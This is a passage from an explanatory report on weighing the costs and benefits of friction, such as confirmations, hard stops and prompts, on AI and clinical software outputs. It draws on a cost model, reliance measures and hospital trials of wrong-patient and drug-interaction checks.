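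Naming the affected topic doesn't seem to be enough to prevent spillover. The message in Collins and colleagues' experiment said which topic the scores referred to, but people still asked for less help in biology. Collins and colleagues leave the search for frictions with less spillover to future work. A useful follow-up would give one group the extra click without the scores and another group the scores without the click. It would tell a third group, when they reached biology, that the model gets nine out of ten questions right.

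## How can the benefits and costs be weighed and measured?

The same friction can catch errors, spoil right answers, use up time and delay urgent action. To decide whether it is worth adding, a designer has to put these effects on a common scale. The simple model below, which is this report's own, gives the net value *V* of adding friction to one output:

*V* = *p*·*d*·*H* − (1 − *p*)·*f*·*L* − *T* − *D*

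- *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong.
- *d* is the extra share of wrong outputs that people catch and put right because of the friction.
- *H* is the harm that each extra catch averts.
- *f* is the extra share of right outputs that people reject because of the friction.
- *L* is the loss from each of those rejections.
- *T* is the cost of the user's time.
- *D* is the expected harm from delay.

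These letters have different meanings in signal detection theory, so *d* here is not the sensitivity *d′*. This model multiplies the chance of an error by its severity. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* leaves open how to combine the two.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 4% are wrong. Adding friction raises the share of errors that people catch by 25 percentage points, and each error caught prevents $2,000 of harm. It also makes people reject another 3% of the correct outputs, at a loss of $150 each. The friction takes 20 seconds per output, the user's time costs $90 an hour, and the delay does no harm.

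| | Friction on all 1,000 outputs | The same, after habituation | Friction on 100 flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that get the friction | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Extra errors caught | 10 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Harm averted | 20,000 | 6,400 | 12,000 |
| Extra right outputs rejected | 28.8 | 28.8 | 2.3 |
| Loss from those rejections | 4,320 | 4,320 | 342 |
| Cost of time | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| Net gain | 15,180 | 1,580 | 11,608 |

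In this example, time is the smallest cost, although it is the one users tend to complain about. The spoiled answers cost more than eight times as much.

In the middle column, habituation cuts *d* from 25 points to 8, which removes about 90% of the gain. This assumes that people still spend 20 seconds on each output and reject just as many correct ones. People who have stopped reading would probably click through faster and reject fewer outputs, so the gain might shrink by less. With the other figures unchanged, the friction breaks even when *d* is about 6 points.

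The result also depends heavily on who else checks the output. *H* is the harm that a catch averts, which can be much less than the harm the error could have done. If a pharmacist would have caught three-quarters of these errors anyway, *H* falls to 500 and the gain from friction on all 1,000 outputs falls to 180. People may also check less carefully because they expect a later check. One clinician described relying on the pharmacist to catch errors in hurried orders (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023, *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*).

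An average value for *H* can be misleading. Suppose 36 of the 40 errors are trivial, with a harm of 100 each, and the other four are grave, with a harm of 19,100 each. The average is still 2,000. But if the friction catches ten trivial errors and no grave ones, it averts only 1,000 of harm, for a net loss of 3,820. This could easily happen if the grave errors are also subtle, so it helps to estimate *d* separately for serious errors.

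The model compares friction with doing nothing, but the real alternative may be a different fix. Many hospitals used to record newborns under names such as "Babygirl Jackson", which are easy to confuse. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one neonatal intensive care unit added the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson", and the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%. This was a before-and-after study, so other changes may have contributed. But the new names create no extra work for prescribers, and any friction added in the same unit would have to prevent enough of the remaining errors to justify the time and effort it takes.

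### Applying friction to some outputs only

In the last column of the table, a detector flags 100 outputs that contain 24 of the 40 errors. Adding friction only to these outputs achieves 76% of the full gain with a tenth of the interruptions.

On these figures, friction on everything is still better by 3,572. The 900 unflagged outputs contain 16 errors, a rate of 1.8%, and friction is worthwhile on any output with more than about a 1% chance of being wrong. That threshold comes from setting *V* to zero and solving for *p*:

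*p** = (*f*·*L* + *T* + *D*) / (*d*·*H* + *f*·*L*)

In the example, the threshold is 5 / 504.5, or about 1%. If an error would cost 200,000 instead of 2,000, the threshold drops to about 0.01%. A fixed confidence cut-off is a poor trigger for friction because the same level of doubt can justify friction on a large payment but not on a small one.

The main argument for selective friction is that each interruption makes people less attentive to the next, which the formula doesn't account for. Suppose a friction that appears on 100 outputs keeps its *d* of 25 points. If the same friction on all 1,000 outputs has a *d* below about 20.5, the selective version is better. The experiments on repeated warnings found much larger declines, so selective friction will often be better over a period of months. It also has more room for error, because it breaks even at a *d* of less than 1 point.

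Spillover onto unflagged outputs can reverse this. If people take the absence of a flag as a sign of safety, and the share of the 16 unflagged errors they catch falls by 10 percentage points, the loss is 3,200. If the flags make people suspicious and they reject another 1% of the 884 correct unflagged outputs, the loss is 1,326. Tests of selective friction therefore need to measure how people handle unflagged outputs. Adding the friction to a small random sample of these outputs would also help estimate how many errors the detector misses.

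When an AI agent carries out a long task, the designer also has to decide when to interrupt. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier models of when to interrupt, such as those of the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, covered single decisions. In a long task, one mistake can spoil every step after it. If each of 30 steps had a 5% chance of error, the agent would finish without a mistake only about 21% of the time. A person who checks only at the end would usually have to find the mistake and redo what followed. Checking every step avoids this, but one person Zhou and colleagues interviewed would rather do the task themselves.

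One model chooses checkpoints that minimise the expected time for the whole task, including time spent checking, finding and correcting mistakes, and redoing work. In a test, 48 people supervised agents and corrected the agents' mistakes. Compared with a single check at the end, the intermediate checks cut task time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

This is encouraging because adding friction saved time in this case. But the model accounts only for lost time, which suits tasks where a mistake just means more work. If step 17 sends money to a stranger, the designer should put a check before it, regardless of where the schedule places checks.

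### Six questions to ask of any output

A designer rarely has good figures for every term at the start. The terms still suggest six questions that are easier to answer roughly.

| Question | Part of the model | Friction is more promising when |
|---|---|---|
| How often are outputs wrong? | *p* | Errors are common enough to reward checking |
| Can the user check the output? | *d* and *f* | The user has evidence that the AI lacks, or can see the AI's evidence quickly |
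| Can the action be undone? | *H* | Reversing it is impossible or very costly |
| What does delay cost? | *T* and *D* | A short wait does no harm |
| How often does the friction appear? | *T*, and *d* over time | Most outputs pass without it |
| Who bears the harm? | *H* and *L*, for each person affected | The harm falls on someone other than the user |

Designers can easily overestimate how well people check an AI's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. When the interface listed the agent's steps at length, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. Their standards for a correct result were also subjective and changed along the way. A confirmation button under such a list would have a *d* close to zero, which no value of *H* can offset.

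Reversibility gets the most attention in advice to developers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends deciding when to interrupt an agent by considering whether the action is reversible, how confident the agent is, the cost of the action, whether it affects other people or systems, and whether the agent has done it before in the same context. The last criterion is useful because a routine action has a track record from which to estimate *p*.

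However, the guide also recommends asking for approval of every irreversible action, including sending emails. Someone whose agent sends 50 emails a day would soon approve them without reading, including any that needed checking. The list leaves out how often the prompts appear and whether the user can judge the action. It might be better to ask only about emails with new recipients or attachments.

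Delay matters most in emergencies. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes a kind of friction in which AI systems argue with each other in front of the user. It would prohibit this friction where time is extremely short and no human could override the system, and also in low-stakes searches for information. It treats the friction as essential for difficult judgements in areas such as healthcare and the courts.

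Sorting by field like this is too coarse, because a hospital handles both cardiac arrests and routine repeat prescriptions. The expected harm of delay can also be large even if harmful delays are rare. If waiting caused a single harm worth 20,000 across the 1,000 outputs in the example, the gain of 15,180 would become a loss of 4,820.

*Drag or Traction* observes that research has focused on whether to add friction and not on who bears the burden. One designer in that study copied the AI's output word for word when there was no friction, and rejected friction outright. So the people who would gain most from friction may be the least willing to accept it. The paper suggests having the AI share the work, for instance by offering several readings of its own output for the user to choose from.

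Since most of the harm falls on patients, a doctor who considers only the consequences for herself will want too little friction. A total can also hide an unfair distribution. If a detector flags correct outputs about one group more often than correct outputs about another, the first group bears more of the delays and rejections.

### Harms that resist a price

It is hard to put a sensible price on a death, a wrongful arrest or the exposure of someone's sexuality, but often an exact price isn't needed. In the example, friction on all the outputs catches 10 errors at a total cost of 4,820, so it is worthwhile if averting an error is worth more than 482. Almost everyone will agree that averting a serious injury is worth more than that. The price matters only when reasonable people could disagree about whether it is above the break-even point.

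Another option is to leave the effects in their own units. A hospital committee that includes patients could consider a proposal to catch 10 more errors in return for 29 needless rejections and five and a half hours of staff time. That is easier to judge than a single figure in dollars, and it lets people object to one of the effects. The committee still has to make the trade-off, and turning down the proposal implies that the errors aren't worth $482 each to prevent.

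Some people might say that the police should never arrest someone on a face match alone, however long a second check takes. An absolute rule like this protects individuals, whereas adding up gains and losses can let many small savings outweigh one person's ruin. But for risks that nobody can reduce to zero, an absolute rule would justify unlimited friction. It seems better to reserve absolute rules for a few actions, such as arrest, and to weigh gains against losses for everything else.

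The most serious harms are also often too rare to measure. A trial of 1,000 outputs may contain no fatal errors, so it would provide almost no evidence about deaths. Experts then have to estimate how often each type of error leads to serious harm, and the designer should check whether the decision would change if their estimates were wrong by a factor of ten.

### Estimating each term

To estimate *p*, independent reviewers can audit a random sample of outputs. The sample usually has to be larger than people expect, because even if reviewers find no errors in 300 outputs, the true rate could be as high as 1%. This upper limit comes from a standard approximation, 3 divided by the number of outputs checked. In the worked example, friction roughly breaks even at a 1% error rate.

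Software can record how long each step takes, which gives *T*. Researchers can estimate *D* by comparing how long urgent actions take with and without the friction, and by having specialists review the longest delays. Estimating *H* and *L* requires estimating what would have happened next, including whether anyone would have caught the error later.

Estimating *d* and *f* requires an experiment. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the friction, give both groups correct and incorrect outputs, and compare which ones each group accepts. The researchers know which outputs are wrong because they planted the errors, but in a hospital they would have to use fictional patients or intercept the errors before anyone could act on them.

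The experiment has to be much larger to measure *f* than to measure *d*. Suppose people catch 40% of errors without friction and 65% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group needs about 60 wrong outputs. If people reject 5% of right outputs without friction and 8% with it, each group needs about 1,060 right ones. (Both figures assume independent decisions, so they should be higher if each person makes many.)

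Many experiments use AI outputs that are wrong about half the time, so that researchers have plenty of errors to study. With 120 outputs in each group, such an experiment would probably detect the benefit of friction but almost certainly miss its cost. It would also make people more suspicious than they would be at work, where errors are rarer. Planting a few errors among many correct outputs is more expensive but gives a fairer test.

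### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers often say that people should rely on an AI "appropriately", accepting its right advice and rejecting its wrong advice. A single score for this can be misleading. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and people's acceptance rate rises by 5 percentage points for both right and wrong advice. They accept four more right suggestions and one more wrong one, so the combined score rises by three, although they are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

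In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the combined score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

Two separate measures avoid this problem. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* reproduces their definitions from Schemmer and colleagues (2023):

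- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the right answer, out of all cases where the person started with a wrong answer and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person keeps the right answer, out of all cases where the person started with a right answer and the AI was wrong.

Good friction raises relative self-reliance without lowering relative AI reliance. Both need to be measured, because the same design can move them in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on the case's features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. The confidence intervals were wide (0.3% to 32.9% higher, and 1.0% to 24.6% lower), so the direction of each effect is more certain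 than its size.

Researchers don't measure the benefits and costs of friction equally often. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 reported overreliance but only 8 reported underreliance. They list cognitive forcing among the methods with a positive influence, while *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes it as reducing overreliance but increasing wrongful rejection of advice. Both descriptions can be true, and a reader's conclusion may depend on which measure the experiment reported.

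Relative measures can also distort tests of friction because they require the person's own answer before the AI's advice appears, and answering first is itself a form of cognitive forcing. Of the 22 experiments, 20 collected this initial answer. The "no friction" group in such an experiment already has some friction, which could make an added step look less useful than it would be in an ordinary product. A third group that sees the AI's output immediately would show how much difference this makes.

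Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the experiments used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Most measured one-off interactions, so this literature provides little evidence about how *d* and *f* change over months of professional use.

### Is friction the right remedy?

Even separate measures don't show why people make bad decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the loss from those decisions into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

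For example, suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 prescriptions, and exactly one of them is right each time. In 60 cases the recording of the consultation is clear, and the AI is right in 80% of them. In the other 40 it is noisy, and the AI is right in only 30%. Always following the AI would give 60 right answers, and always following the doctor would give 40. The best policy is to follow the AI when the recording is clear and the doctor when it is noisy, which would give 76 right answers.

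Now suppose the doctor follows the AI in 40 of the 100 cases, chosen without regard to the recording. She gets 48 right, which is 28 below the best policy. If she had still followed the AI only 40 times but always on clear recordings, she would have got 64. So 12 of the 28 lost answers come from following the AI too rarely, and 16 come from choosing the wrong cases. (Guo and colleagues divide both losses by 16, the gap between 76 and 60, so that they can compare different experiments.)

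The two losses need different remedies. A doctor who underestimates the AI may only need to know its accuracy. For one who knows its accuracy but doesn't look closely enough at individual cases, Guo and colleagues suggest cognitive forcing, better incentives or a better display. In this example, friction that made the doctor more cautious in every case would increase the reliance loss, while a prompt that appeared only on noisy recordings could reduce the discrimination loss.

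The method also weighs mistakes by the difference in reliability between the doctor and the AI. Following the AI when it is only slightly less reliable than the doctor counts for little, even if the answer turns out to be wrong. The method's main drawback for everyday use is that it needs an answer key and the doctor's independent answer for every case.

### Finding errors in hospital logs

Hospitals can study some real errors without planting any. The retract-and-reorder measure uses order logs to identify cases where a clinician cancels an order within 10 minutes and places it for a different patient within the next 10. Adelman and colleagues used it in their trial of wrong-patient checks. Researchers phoned clinicians soon after such events and confirmed that about 76% were wrong-patient orders. The measure identified more than 5,000 wrong-patient orders in a year at one large medical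 centre, according to Columbia University, while voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year at an average hospital.

Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, extend the method to orders that a clinician cancels and re-enters for the same patient with one detail changed. In one year at their health system, clinicians cancelled and re-entered 20,153 medication orders with a new dose and 12,353 with a new frequency. The fatal methotrexate case was a frequency error. In an early validation, 130 of 151 frequency changes (86%) were real frequency errors. The other 21 were legitimate changes or errors of another type. A change in an insulin dose from 29 units to 30 may only reflect what the pharmacy has available, while a change from 3 to 30 is probably a correction.

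The time window affects how large a trial has to be. When Spector and colleagues allowed 30 minutes for the cancellation instead of 5, they found about twice as many events, and the share of those events that were real errors barely changed. A trial using the longer window would need about half the sample.

The measure misses errors that nobody catches and errors that someone other than the prescriber catches. Garrod and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists cancelled nearly half of the medication errors that the researchers identified.

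A change in the count can also be hard to interpret, because friction that works can lower or raise it. A check before the order screen opens should lower the count by preventing wrong-patient orders. An alert after the clinician has chosen a drug may raise it by prompting her to cancel a mistake she would otherwise have missed. AHRQ (2022), a report to the American agency for healthcare research, describes a study of alerts in which researchers expected the errors clinicians intercepted themselves to rise by about 25%, from 158 to 196 per 100,000 orders. Researchers should state the expected direction in advance and audit a sample of completed orders to see whether uncaught errors fell.

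Counting retracted orders also misses errors in AI drafts that doctors correct before signing, because the wrong order is never placed. Spector and colleagues' searches also exclude orders that a computer created. A hospital would need to record what the AI drafted, what the doctor changed and what she withdrew after signing. Even then, an edit wouldn't prove that the draft was wrong, because she may have preferred an equally good drug. Phoning a sample of doctors would also help show which edits corrected errors.

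### What a caught error costs

An emergency department study shows how to use such counts and how easily they can mislead. Green and colleagues added a box showing the patient's name, birth date and record number that physicians could not close for 2.5 seconds. According to NEJM Journal Watch, wrong-patient orders in the five departments fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. Each averted error took 1.5 hours of physician time, or 135 dollars at the invented rate of 90 dollars an hour.

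That low cost is for preventing errors that physicians would have caught themselves within minutes. The real benefit lies in preventing the errors they would not have caught. Spector and colleagues note that near misses are up to 100 times as common as errors that reach the patient. If the ratio here was 100 to 1 and the pause reduced both kinds by the same proportion, stopping one error from reaching a patient took 150 hours of physician time, or 13,500 dollars. The pause could still be worthwhile if enough of those errors were dangerous.

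The effect faded less than research on habituation might suggest. The Hospitalist reports that wrong-patient orders were down by 30% at first and still down by 25% two years later. The study compared periods before and after the change and was not randomised, but it is one of the few with such a long follow-up. The effect may have lasted partly because the box asked about something the physician could check at a glance.

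### Trials, follow-up and stopping rules

Friction that seems sensible may not reduce errors, so its benefit should be tested in a trial. American safety guidance from 2016 recommended that hospital software let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. This was sensible, because clinicians had said that after an interruption they sometimes placed orders in the wrong open record. Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, compared the one-record limit with a limit of four in a randomised trial with 3,356 clinicians and nearly 4.5 million ordering sessions. The stricter limit did not reduce wrong-patient orders.

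Restricting clinicians' systems may also have done harm. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, report that clinicians worked around the restrictions in risky ways, such as using a colleague's log-in or giving orders verbally. The 2024 revision of the guidance dropped the recommendation. A trial limited to the order screen would have missed these workarounds, so researchers should also interview staff and check whether activity moves elsewhere.

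Randomising people is usually better than randomising outputs. If a doctor sees friction on half of her drafts, her habits on those drafts may affect how she treats the rest, and the comparison will not detect this spillover. Where colleagues share work or copy each other's habits, researchers can randomise whole wards or offices, though they then need more participants. Including a group that gets a simpler fix, such as patient photographs, would show whether friction adds any further benefit.

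The trial should also last long enough for the novelty to wear off. Measuring *d* and *f* in the first week, after three months and after a year would show whether the benefit fades faster than the cost.

Researchers should write down in advance which results would be a reason to remove or redesign the friction, such as a *d* below 6 points at the three-month check in the worked example. They should also fix the dates of these checks, because a noisy estimate inspected every day will eventually cross almost any threshold by chance.

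Serious harm from delay should be acted on sooner and with less evidence, because it may be too rare to ever reach statistical significance. Researchers ended one trial of a hard stop early because it delayed treatment. An independent group should review each serious delay as it happens and have the authority to switch the friction off.

Frictions also need review after the trial, since the software, the staff and the AI's error rate all change. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's news service (VUMC, 2022) describes Clickbusters, a programme in which physicians, nurses and pharmacists volunteered to review the hospital's alerts. They examined the clinical reason for each alert and how often people disregarded it, then recommended changes for the programme's sponsors or a clinical committee to decide on.

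In two three-month rounds, they reviewed 84 of the hospital's 419 alerts. The hospital turned off 10, modified 42 and left 32 unchanged. Alerts had been firing about 488,000 times a week, and the changes cut this by more than 70,000, or about 15%. Only about 43,000 firings a week had interrupted anyone, so VUMC can't be right to call all of the removed firings interruptive. The hospital's informatics team also reviews every alert at least once every two years.

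This is a practical way to remove friction that does more harm than good, and clinicians seem to want it. Those interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* asked for fewer and better-targeted alerts, and the study recommends putting more resources into retiring old ones. But a fall in alerts doesn't show that patients are as safe as before, and prizes for impact could tempt volunteers to remove too much. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* concludes that hospitals can cut alerts without compromising safety. If it's unclear whether a particular alert can be cut safely, a hospital could switch it off for a random half of its clinicians and compare how many errors each half makes.

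## How much friction do clinical outputs need?

The hard stop that delayed patients' treatment also changed prescribing a great deal. It blocked orders combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. In an overlapping trial, the same research group tested milder friction on another warfarin combination and found no benefit. Neither trial involved AI, but a hospital adding friction to AI-drafted orders faces the same choice between a block that can delay necessary treatment and a prompt that may have no effect.

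### A block and a prompt

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the first trial, which randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. Half met a "nearly hard stop", which they could get past only by phoning the pharmacy or entering one specific reason, preventing a type of pneumonia. The other half saw no alert, but a pharmacist phoned them about the risk, as hospital policy already required. The trial therefore compared a block with a phone call rather than with a soft warning or no intervention.

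*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested the milder friction, an alert that clinicians had to answer, against the ordering system's standard passive alert. The alerts concerned prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which also raise the risk of bleeding.

| | Block | Required response |
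|---|---|---|
| Drug ordered with warfarin | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Anti-inflammatory painkillers |
| What the control group received | A pharmacist's phone call | A passive alert on the screen |
| Clinicians in the trial | 1,971 | 1,963 |
| Desired response with the new friction | 57% of 194 alerts | 25% of 464 alerts |
| Desired response in the control group | 13.5% of 148 orders that would have triggered an alert | 28% of 560 alerts |

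Requiring a response did no better than the passive alert. The adjusted odds of inappropriate ordering were 22% higher when a response was required, but the margin of error runs from 31% lower to more than twice as high. A modest benefit is still possible, but the trial weakens the case that alerts work by interrupting people.

Differences in the strength of the friction probably explain much of the contrast between the trials. But doctors may also worry less about a painkiller than about the antibiotic, and the control groups received different things.

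Both trials counted a response as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug that triggered the alert. A doctor who gave up on an antibiotic that her patient urgently needed would count as a success. The 57% therefore shows how often the block stopped clinicians, whether or not the order was appropriate. The measure may also understate the pharmacists' effect, because the first trial looked only at the ten minutes after each order. It would probably have missed a doctor who changed her mind after a pharmacist phoned half an hour later.

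The hospital's ethics board was at first so sure the block would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers check for harm every month, and those checks led the board to end the trial early. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

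The block produced about 85 more desired responses than expected at the control group's rate. But the alerts concerned only 52 patients, some of them repeatedly. If the effect was the same for each patient, the block kept about 23 of them off the combination and delayed treatment for four, or about six kept off it for each one delayed. Whether that benefit justifies the delays depends on how many of the six would have bled, which Strom and Schinnar say the trial did not establish.

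A call to the pharmacy takes minutes, so the block alone can't explain a three-day delay. More likely, the order disappeared and nobody went back to it. A hospital might improve the ratio by keeping each blocked order on a pharmacist's list and having the pharmacist phone if the doctor hasn't resolved it within an hour. That would combine the two arms of the trial, but nobody has tested it here.

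The block also lost some of its effect over time. The share of desired responses was highest in the first three months and then fell steadily, although the two groups still differed when the trial ended. Fading attention doesn't fully explain the decline, because clinicians couldn't dismiss this alert with a click, and they may have learned how to get orders past the block.

After the trial, the hospitals went back to relying on a pharmacist's call. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. A hard stop doesn't suit a combination with this many legitimate exceptions. It works better for daily methotrexate, because a cancer diagnosis in the record identifies most of the patients who should have it.

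### When doctors have to ask for a password

*Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes a hard stop at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. When a doctor orders two drugs whose package inserts warn against combining them, the system blocks the order. To continue, the doctor has to contact a pharmacist for a password, which changes daily, and select a reason.

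Over a year, doctors faced 170 separate decisions of this kind. They cancelled 59 of the orders and got a password for the other 111 (65%). That rate is similar to override rates for ordinary soft warnings, but these doctors almost certainly noticed the alert, because they had to ask a pharmacist for the password. Many of the overrides were probably sound. Nasuhara and colleagues found no record of harm from the combinations, though with only 111 cases the true rate of harm could still be nearly 3%.

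A third of the overrides were for statins with fibrates, two kinds of drug that lower blood fats. Doctors went ahead with this pair in 35 of 43 decisions. If doctors keep deciding, after speaking to a pharmacist, that a pair is acceptable, the hospital should consider replacing the hard stop with a weaker alert.

The friction also caused problems. Some doctors who were new to the system clicked "cancel" to dismiss the alert and accidentally cancelled the order. The system blocked doctors again when they reordered the same drugs for the same patient, so the log contained 1,449 alerts for the 170 decisions, or more than eight each. Nasuhara and colleagues suggest switching off the alert temporarily once a doctor has overridden it for that patient. Doctors had to give a reason, but nearly all of them selected "others", so the form wasn't useful, although the conversation with the pharmacist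 may have been.

### Prescribing alerts in general

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that alerts benefited prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. These included 8 of the 13 randomised trials and 50 of the 56 studies that compared prescribing over time, but only 12 of those 56 accounted for seasonal changes. Weaker study designs seem to make alerts look more effective than they are.

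Better prescribing also doesn't guarantee healthier patients. Only 11 of the studies reported patient outcomes. Seven found improvements, such as fewer falls or shorter stays in intensive care, and one found a rise in surgical infections.

The alerts with the best record compared an order with a known fact. Drug allergy alerts improved prescribing in all four studies that tested them separately, dose range checks in six of seven, and alerts based on laboratory results in nine of eleven. There are few studies, and counting the favourable ones ignores how large each benefit was. Still, the results fit the evidence that friction works better when people can check it quickly. Software can also run these checks on an AI draft before a doctor sees it, which leaves the doctor with fewer prompts to answer.

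### Orders for the wrong patient

In the trial by Adelman and colleagues, re-entering the patient's details prevented more wrong-patient orders than clicking to confirm did. The confidence intervals for the two reductions (29% to 50% for re-entry and 2% to 28% for the click) don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Displaying the patient's photograph may work nearly as well without interrupting anyone. In the Boston emergency department covered by *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians placed and then retracted 186 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 without a photograph and 133 with one. After adjusting for other differences, the odds of such an order were 43% lower with a photograph.

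The paper describes this as a larger effect than earlier interventions achieved, but the effects were measured differently. The 43% figure is based on individual orders, so a doctor who places five orders in the wrong record adds five to the total. Adelman and colleagues counted ordering sessions, and by that measure the reduction with photographs was 35%.

| Check | Reduction in odds, by session | Extra work for the prescriber | Randomised? |
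|---|---|---|---|
| Click to confirm | 16% | One click | Yes |
| Re-enter the patient's details | 40% | About 6.6 seconds | Yes |
| Photograph, Boston emergency department | 35% | None | No |
| Photograph, Atlanta children's hospitals | 40% | None | No |

The last row comes from *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024), which covered 3.4 million ordering sessions.

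In Boston, the sickest patients were less likely to have a photograph, but clinicians made fewer wrong-patient errors with these patients. This would make photographs look less effective than they are, and adjusting for it and other factors increased the estimated benefit.

The Atlanta hospitals' overall error rate fell by 24% after they fully introduced photographs, a drop that is harder to explain. Photographs were present in 17% of sessions across the study. Even if all of those sessions came after the full launch, they would make up only about a third of sessions in that period, and a 40% reduction in a third of sessions would lower the overall rate by about 13%. Another factor or chance probably contributed to the drop.

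Photographs also protect some patients less than others. The Atlanta hospitals didn't photograph babies under six months old, who are among the easiest patients to confuse. Black and Hispanic children were less likely than other children to have a photograph. A hospital that relies on photographs should check which patients don't have one.

Even so, photographs seem the better first step because they cost little. The Boston department spent less than $1,600 on equipment. Re-entry is a reasonable addition where errors are common. It takes 6.6 seconds a session, or about 183 hours per 100,000 sessions. If it prevented 40% of errors, each prevented error would take about an hour of clinicians' time at the Boston rate without photographs (474 per 100,000 sessions) and about 14 hours at the Atlanta hospitals' original rate (32 per 100,000). Preventing an error that would otherwise reach a patient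 would take much longer, as with the 2.5-second pause in emergency departments.

The updated American safety guidance that Weatherford and colleagues describe now strongly recommends photographs and electronic identification, such as scanning the barcode on a patient's wristband before giving care. In one analysis, blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name were less than a third as common in facilities that identified patients electronically as in those that didn't. A scan is useful for AI-drafted orders because it doesn't depend on the software that drafted them. But staff can defeat it by scanning a copy of the wristband away from the bedside.

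Software that drafts orders from a conversation creates a new way to place orders for the wrong patient. If the doctor starts recording with the wrong chart open, every order from that visit goes into that chart. It would make sense to confirm the patient's identity when recording starts, which takes one check per visit instead of one per order.

### AI advice about a diagnosis

Wrong advice about a diagnosis is harder to catch than a wrong-patient order, because it can change what the doctor believes.

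*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists were given suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
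|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Their accuracy over the 40 mammograms works out at about 71%, almost the same as the suggestions' 70%. The less experienced groups would have been more accurate if they had copied every suggestion.

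The experimenters scripted the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust. But the ten correct suggestions at the start resemble a hospital's pilot of a good tool, where people watch it succeed for weeks before they see its first serious error. A hospital should therefore be wary of removing friction because a tool has done well so far, unless someone has audited its errors.

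The figures also suggest that less experienced readers should get more friction. Hospitals could easily arrange this, since they know who their trainees are. A trainee could record her own rating before seeing the AI's. For an experienced radiologist, it might be enough to require a second look when her rating differs from the AI's. This is only an inference, since the experiment didn't test any friction.

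Answering before they saw the AI's output didn't help the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial, and cited sources can make wrong advice more convincing. For a diagnosis, a more promising prompt would ask the doctor to explain a finding that doesn't fit the AI's suggestion. If an AI suggests a muscle strain for a patient's chest pain, the interface could show her abnormal blood test beside the suggestion and ask the doctor to account for it. The software needs a separate way to choose that finding, because a model that overlooked the blood test when making the diagnosis may overlook it again.

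Researchers have begun to design trials around faulty advice from language models. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to measure automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT-4o. The related paper *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares physicians given erroneous recommendations with physicians given error-free ones. That design isolates the harm from wrong advice, but it can't show whether friction would reduce that harm.

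*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* comes closer, because it randomised 72 physicians to test a nudge meant to match their scrutiny to the accuracy of each recommendation. Each physician judged six written cases, which gives 216 judgements per group if the groups were equal. That is enough to detect a large increase in the number of errors caught, but far too few to detect a small increase in wrongly rejected recommendations, so a trial of this size could miss that harm.

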